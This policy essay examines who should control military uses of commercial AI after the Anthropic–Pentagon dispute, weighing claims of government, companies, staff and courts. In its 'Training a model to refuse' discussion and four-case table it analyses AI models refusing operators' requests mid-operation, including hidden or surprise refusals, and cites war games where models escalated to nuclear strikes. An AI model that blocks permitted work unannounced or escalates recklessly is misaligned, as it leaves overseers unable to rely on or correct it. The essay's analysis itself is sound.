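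None of this helps much if the people nominally in charge cannot keep up. Lipsky warns that a person in the decision chain provides little control if they don't know enough to spot the system's errors. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats human control of fighting at machine speed as a more basic question than the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Summers wants the government to redesign oversight for that speed.

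### A private firm's right to refuse

The companies' simplest argument is that a firm may ordinarily choose its customers, whether or not it has any special expertise. If it may refuse a sale altogether, it may also offer to sell on limited terms, which gives the customer an extra option. Because the customer can still buy elsewhere and Congress can still compel supply, a firm that declines some lawful uses of its product is not governing anyone. Amodei and OpenAI have both defended their limits on roughly this ground.

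Critics say these scruples are selective. Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026) points out that Amodei has predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and drive unemployment to 20 per cent, while his company sells the technology as fast as it can. Others have asked why a company with moral doubts about military uses ever sought military work. But a firm is still free to decline one contract even if it should perhaps have declined others. The inconsistency matters more when a company asks the public to trust its judgment. Profit gives it a reason to call a product safe, and a reputation for caution can also be good for business.

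A company has no public mandate, and it can rewrite its own rules, as Google did when it dropped its list of excluded applications in 2025. Neither point undermines a company that claims only the right to refuse a contract, since refusing requires no mandate and a company may change its mind. But it can't then present its restrictions as a protection the public can count on unless it binds itself in a way outsiders can enforce.

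Salvaggio (2026), by contrast, thinks the companies have too little power. In *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, he dismisses the hope that companies will build ethical systems, because governments can "simply seize the property of conscientious objectors". He wrote this ten days after Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. The government has not carried out that threat, so seizure was less certain than he suggested. But his wider point still holds, because a private restriction lasts only while the government tolerates it or a court protects it.

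### What developers know about failure

On weapons, Anthropic relied on its knowledge of how its own models behave:

1. Whoever decides whether a model is fit for a military task must know how it fails at that task.
2. The developer knows this best.
3. So the developer should decide which military tasks its model may do.

A developer's expertise doesn't give it the authority to decide. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), called the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, because being right doesn't make a person the boss. A surgeon knows better than the patient what an operation will do, but the patient decides whether to have it. At most, the developer's expertise means that officials should hear its advice and have a good reason if they go against it.

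The second premise is also only partly true, because outsiders can learn a good deal about how models fail. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games across seven crisis scenarios. The models could choose from 30 actions, including proposing a ceasefire, launching a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, and launching a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way.

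These results are alarming but hard to apply to a real headquarters. Destroying an imaginary city has no consequences for a model, some of the scenarios gave players an incentive to strike first, and the companies have since released more capable models. For the argument about knowledge, it matters more that an academic outside the companies found the pattern.

The armed forces also gather their own evidence. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) draws on war games and describes the Army's several years of trying generative AI in planning events and command exercises. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to build courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. Breaking Defense reported that in Air Force experiments that year, software wrote battle plans faster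 than people could but got some of them wrong.

Some failures appear only in use, where the developer may never see them. In spring 2026 US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI-assisted report wrongly indicated it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Accounts of the cause differ. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and open sources misled the analysts. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, relies on public reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the assessment. If he is right, the chatbot was unreliable and someone had also chosen the wrong tool, a mistake no developer could have discovered by testing its model in a laboratory.

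*From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the Army War College, makes the related argument that reliability is too narrow a test, because good decisions depend on how people, software and command structures work together. The people involved often work under pressure. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). A former senior military official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) said that about two weeks into any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared list and commanders start demanding more targets. Washington Technology also cites an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that language models can make their users think more alike.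 Tired staff who have to find more targets quickly may therefore be poorly placed to catch an error that an AI system presents confidently.

The developer knows things about the model that nobody else does. It chose the training data, knows which behaviours it tried to remove and whether it succeeded, and can compare many versions of the model. It is also well placed to measure how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. But the Pentagon knows the mission, the operators and the accidents. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on alignment in national security, attributes part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to different views of how reliable the models are for military work. Evidence that both sides trusted could narrow such a disagreement.

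The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* is by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. It proposes that developers and the Pentagon design tests together, score each model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission, and approve it for that use alone. The article warns against expecting a general model to perform perfectly at autonomous targeting if nobody trained it for the job, a point Anthropic also made. The developer would contribute evidence and the Pentagon would decide. A developer's knowledge can justify little more authority than that, and it justifies less on surveillance, which is mainly a political question.

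### Staff: conscience without a mandate

Staff who object to military work argue that people are responsible for what they knowingly help to build, and that engineers can foresee some of the harm their models may do. On this view, they may refuse to take part, and they should warn others when they can. Alex Turner and Andreas Kirsch acted on a version of this argument when they left Google DeepMind. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, makes warning others a duty. Its 2018 code of ethics tells members to avoid harm, report signs of risk, and consider whistleblowing if their leaders do nothing. This duty is hard to enforce because programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence that they could lose for breaking their profession's rules.

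Critics of staff who protest reply that the protesters represent no one. Alex Karp of Palantir has made a similar argument. Critics point out that Google hired its staff for their skills, that very few of them signed the April 2026 letter, and that colleagues who favour military work also have consciences.

All of that is true, but it has little force against someone who only refuses to do the work personally, because people don't need to represent anyone else to act on their conscience. American law accepted this even during the Vietnam draft, when it excused men who objected to all war. It did not excuse men who objected only to a particular war, and the Supreme Court upheld that distinction in *Gillette v. United States* (1971). An engineer at Google has more freedom than those conscripts had, because she can resign over a single contract.

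The reply is much stronger when staff try to decide for the whole company. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains why protest and resignation go together. Managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, especially those who are hard to replace, which is why Turner wanted Jeff Dean on his side. OpenAI's employees used the same leverage in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. But this kind of influence depends on how scarce someone's skills are rather than how good their arguments are.

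Staff have a better public claim as witnesses. Feaver, borrowing from research on Congress, noted that overseers can either patrol constantly or rely on others to raise an alarm. Congress can't patrol every classified network, so it depends on people who report problems. Engineers could be among them, although Google's engineers cannot see what users ask on networks cut off from the internet. Staff need no authority of their own to help those who have it use it well.

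### Courts: independent judges of legality

Federal judges, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic, should have the final say on whether the Pentagon has broken the law. They hold office for life, neither bid for nor negotiate contracts, and have to publish reasons that others can criticise. Hardly anyone disputes in principle that judges should settle questions of legality. The government's lawyers argued about how much judges should defer to the secretary on national security, and the two courts that reviewed the blacklisting gave different answers.

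An older complaint is that judges have no mandate either, since they are unelected but can overrule the people's representatives. Alexander Bickel called this the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962). The difficulty is smaller when a court enforces a statute, as Judge Rita Lin mostly did when she held Hegseth to the conditions in section 3252, because legislators wrote the statute and can amend it. It is larger when a court relies on the Constitution, as she did on retaliation, but the First Amendment would give critics of the government little protection if the officials they criticised could decide what it meant.

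The courts' claim is narrow for another reason. They can enforce only the limits that exist, and Congress has enacted few on military AI. A judge who thought fully autonomous weapons reckless would have no statute to stop them. Courts also can't act until someone with standing sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and others who feared that the government was intercepting their foreign communications, because they could not show that it was. Someone whose phone appears on a secret list would face the same obstacle. And judges are slow by military standards. Lin moved quickly, but her final ruling still came almost six months after the designation.

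### When a refusal becomes a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto, while Amodei thought he was declining part of a sale. Either description can fit a refusal, but it works as a veto when the supplier can withhold the product and the buyer has to act before it can find a replacement.

The number of rival suppliers affects how quickly a buyer can replace a supplier. The Pentagon had one AI developer for its classified systems in February 2026 and agreements with eight companies in May. But how quickly it could replace one of them depends less on the number of agreements than on how many suitable models it has already tested and connected to the software that a particular mission needs.

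It also matters whether the suppliers decide separately. *Colgate* protects a firm that refuses on its own, but antitrust law is much harder on firms that refuse together. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more, though it had earlier protected a boycott of white merchants by civil rights campaigners. An agreement among AI companies to reject autonomous weapons would fall somewhere between those cases. Whether or not it was legal, it would come much closer to a veto than anything Anthropic did.

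The best available guide to replacement time is the six months that the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude, which apparently proved too short. A buyer can shorten the time it needs to replace a model by keeping a second one tested and ready for each critical system. If it chooses not to, it shares responsibility for its dependence. The former official writing for Fox News blamed Washington's long reliance on contractors, but Washington chose that reliance without being forced into it by any contractor.

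Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon new permissions but left it everything it already had, including a running copy of Claude that Anthropic could not take away. The refusal was therefore weaker than a veto, even though in February the Pentagon would have needed months to replace Claude and a war with Iran was about to start. Salvaggio cites a Wall Street Journal report that military officials turned to Claude for advice on targeting hours after Trump had blacklisted the company. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the war through Palantir's Maven platform.

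SpaceX's reported shutdown around Kherson, by contrast, meets every part of the test. A supplier's obligations to its customer also change once an operation is under way, because soldiers' lives then depend on the service. If the supplier refuses beforehand, commanders can still adjust their plans.

A Pentagon supplier could keep its right to leave but promise to continue the service for as long as it would reasonably take to find a replacement, so that no commander would lose the service in the middle of a battle.

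### Four cases

Suppose the Pentagon wants a language model to rank targets for an offensive that begins in ten days. A developer with doubts could refuse to sell, sell with limits in the contract, train its model to refuse certain requests, or run the service itself and switch it off once the offensive has begun.

| Case | Executive | Company | Staff | Courts | Is it a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
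| Refusing to sell | Weak, unless Congress has authorised compulsion | Strong | Strong for each person's own labour | Strong on whether a statute compels supply | Only if nobody else can supply in time |
| Selling with contract limits | Strong on whether to accept them; weak on punishing the company for offering them | Strong before signature; afterwards only as the contract provides | Weak, except as advisers | Strong on meaning and breach, if someone sues | Rarely, since the limits are known beforehand |
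| Training a model to refuse | Strong if the company hid the refusal; weaker if it disclosed it | Strong on reliability; weak on policy | Fairly strong as witnesses to how training works | Unsettled | Sometimes, if the refusal is a surprise |
| Switching off during an operation | Very strong | Very weak, except to stop a plain crime | Weak | Strong in principle but too late | Yes |

If the developer refuses to sell, the planners can use another model or work without one. The executive's right to direct the offensive gives it no right to a particular company's software, though Congress could grant one by statute. Without such a statute, a president who wanted to take the model would face the same difficulty as Truman, who seized the steel mills in 1952 without authorization from Congress and lost in the Supreme Court.

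Now suppose the developer sells the model on condition that an officer approves every target. The planners know this ten days ahead, so they can assign enough officers, or decide that the condition makes the model useless and buy another. If a commander drops the condition on the third day because approvals are too slow, then under a contract like Anthropic's, the company can only sue for breach. The commander still makes the operational decision, as the Pentagon says he should, but his department may be liable for breaking the contract.

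A trained refusal is harder to judge because it can interrupt the work without any human deciding at that moment to stop it. If the model refuses on the sixth day to rank sites near hospitals, it may be preventing a crime, or it may have mistaken a disused building for one in use and left the planners four days to work around the refusal.

One argument in favour is that tyrants have needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* notes that authoritarian governments depended on large obedient bureaucracies, and that one per cent of East Germany's population served as informants on top of the full-time secret police. A government with AI agents would have workers that never leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. If software that refuses nothing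 takes over their work, that check disappears without anyone voting to remove it.

Lipsky's main objection is that a model cannot carry moral or legal responsibility. He therefore wants officers to keep making decisions on the use of force, Lebanon24 reports. A soldier who disobeys has to explains himself to a court martial, whereas a model's refusal results from a training decision that an employee made months earlier, probably without this offensive in mind. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes commercial models as part of how armed forces acquire, filter and act on knowledge. Planners notice when a model declines to answer, but they may not notice when its training leads it to rank certain targets low.

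Disclosure answers much of this, because if the developer tells the Pentagon which requests the model will refuse, and the Pentagon can test this before relying on it, a trained refusal works much like a limit in the contract. The planners can send the hospital question to a human analyst from the start. The company's claim is strongest for refusals that reflect what it knows about where the model goes wrong, or that match existing law. It is weak for refusals that settle a disputed question of policy, and Congress could reasonably overrule the company on those. A hidden refusal has no good defence, because it denies the buyer the chance to turn down the deal.

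If the developer instead hosts the model and cuts off access on the first morning of the attack, nearly every argument favours the executive. Elected officials have chosen the operation, soldiers are already in danger, and no court can act within the hour. The company's right to choose its customers doesn't help its case, because it chose this customer and let others rely on that choice.

The one real exception is for clear crimes. Anyone may stop helping with a massacre, and a supplier that knowingly continued could share the guilt. But the exception applies only when the company knows about the crime, and a company that sees prompts without the surrounding intelligence seldom will. For example, a request to rank buildings in a town looks much the same whether they hold missiles or families.
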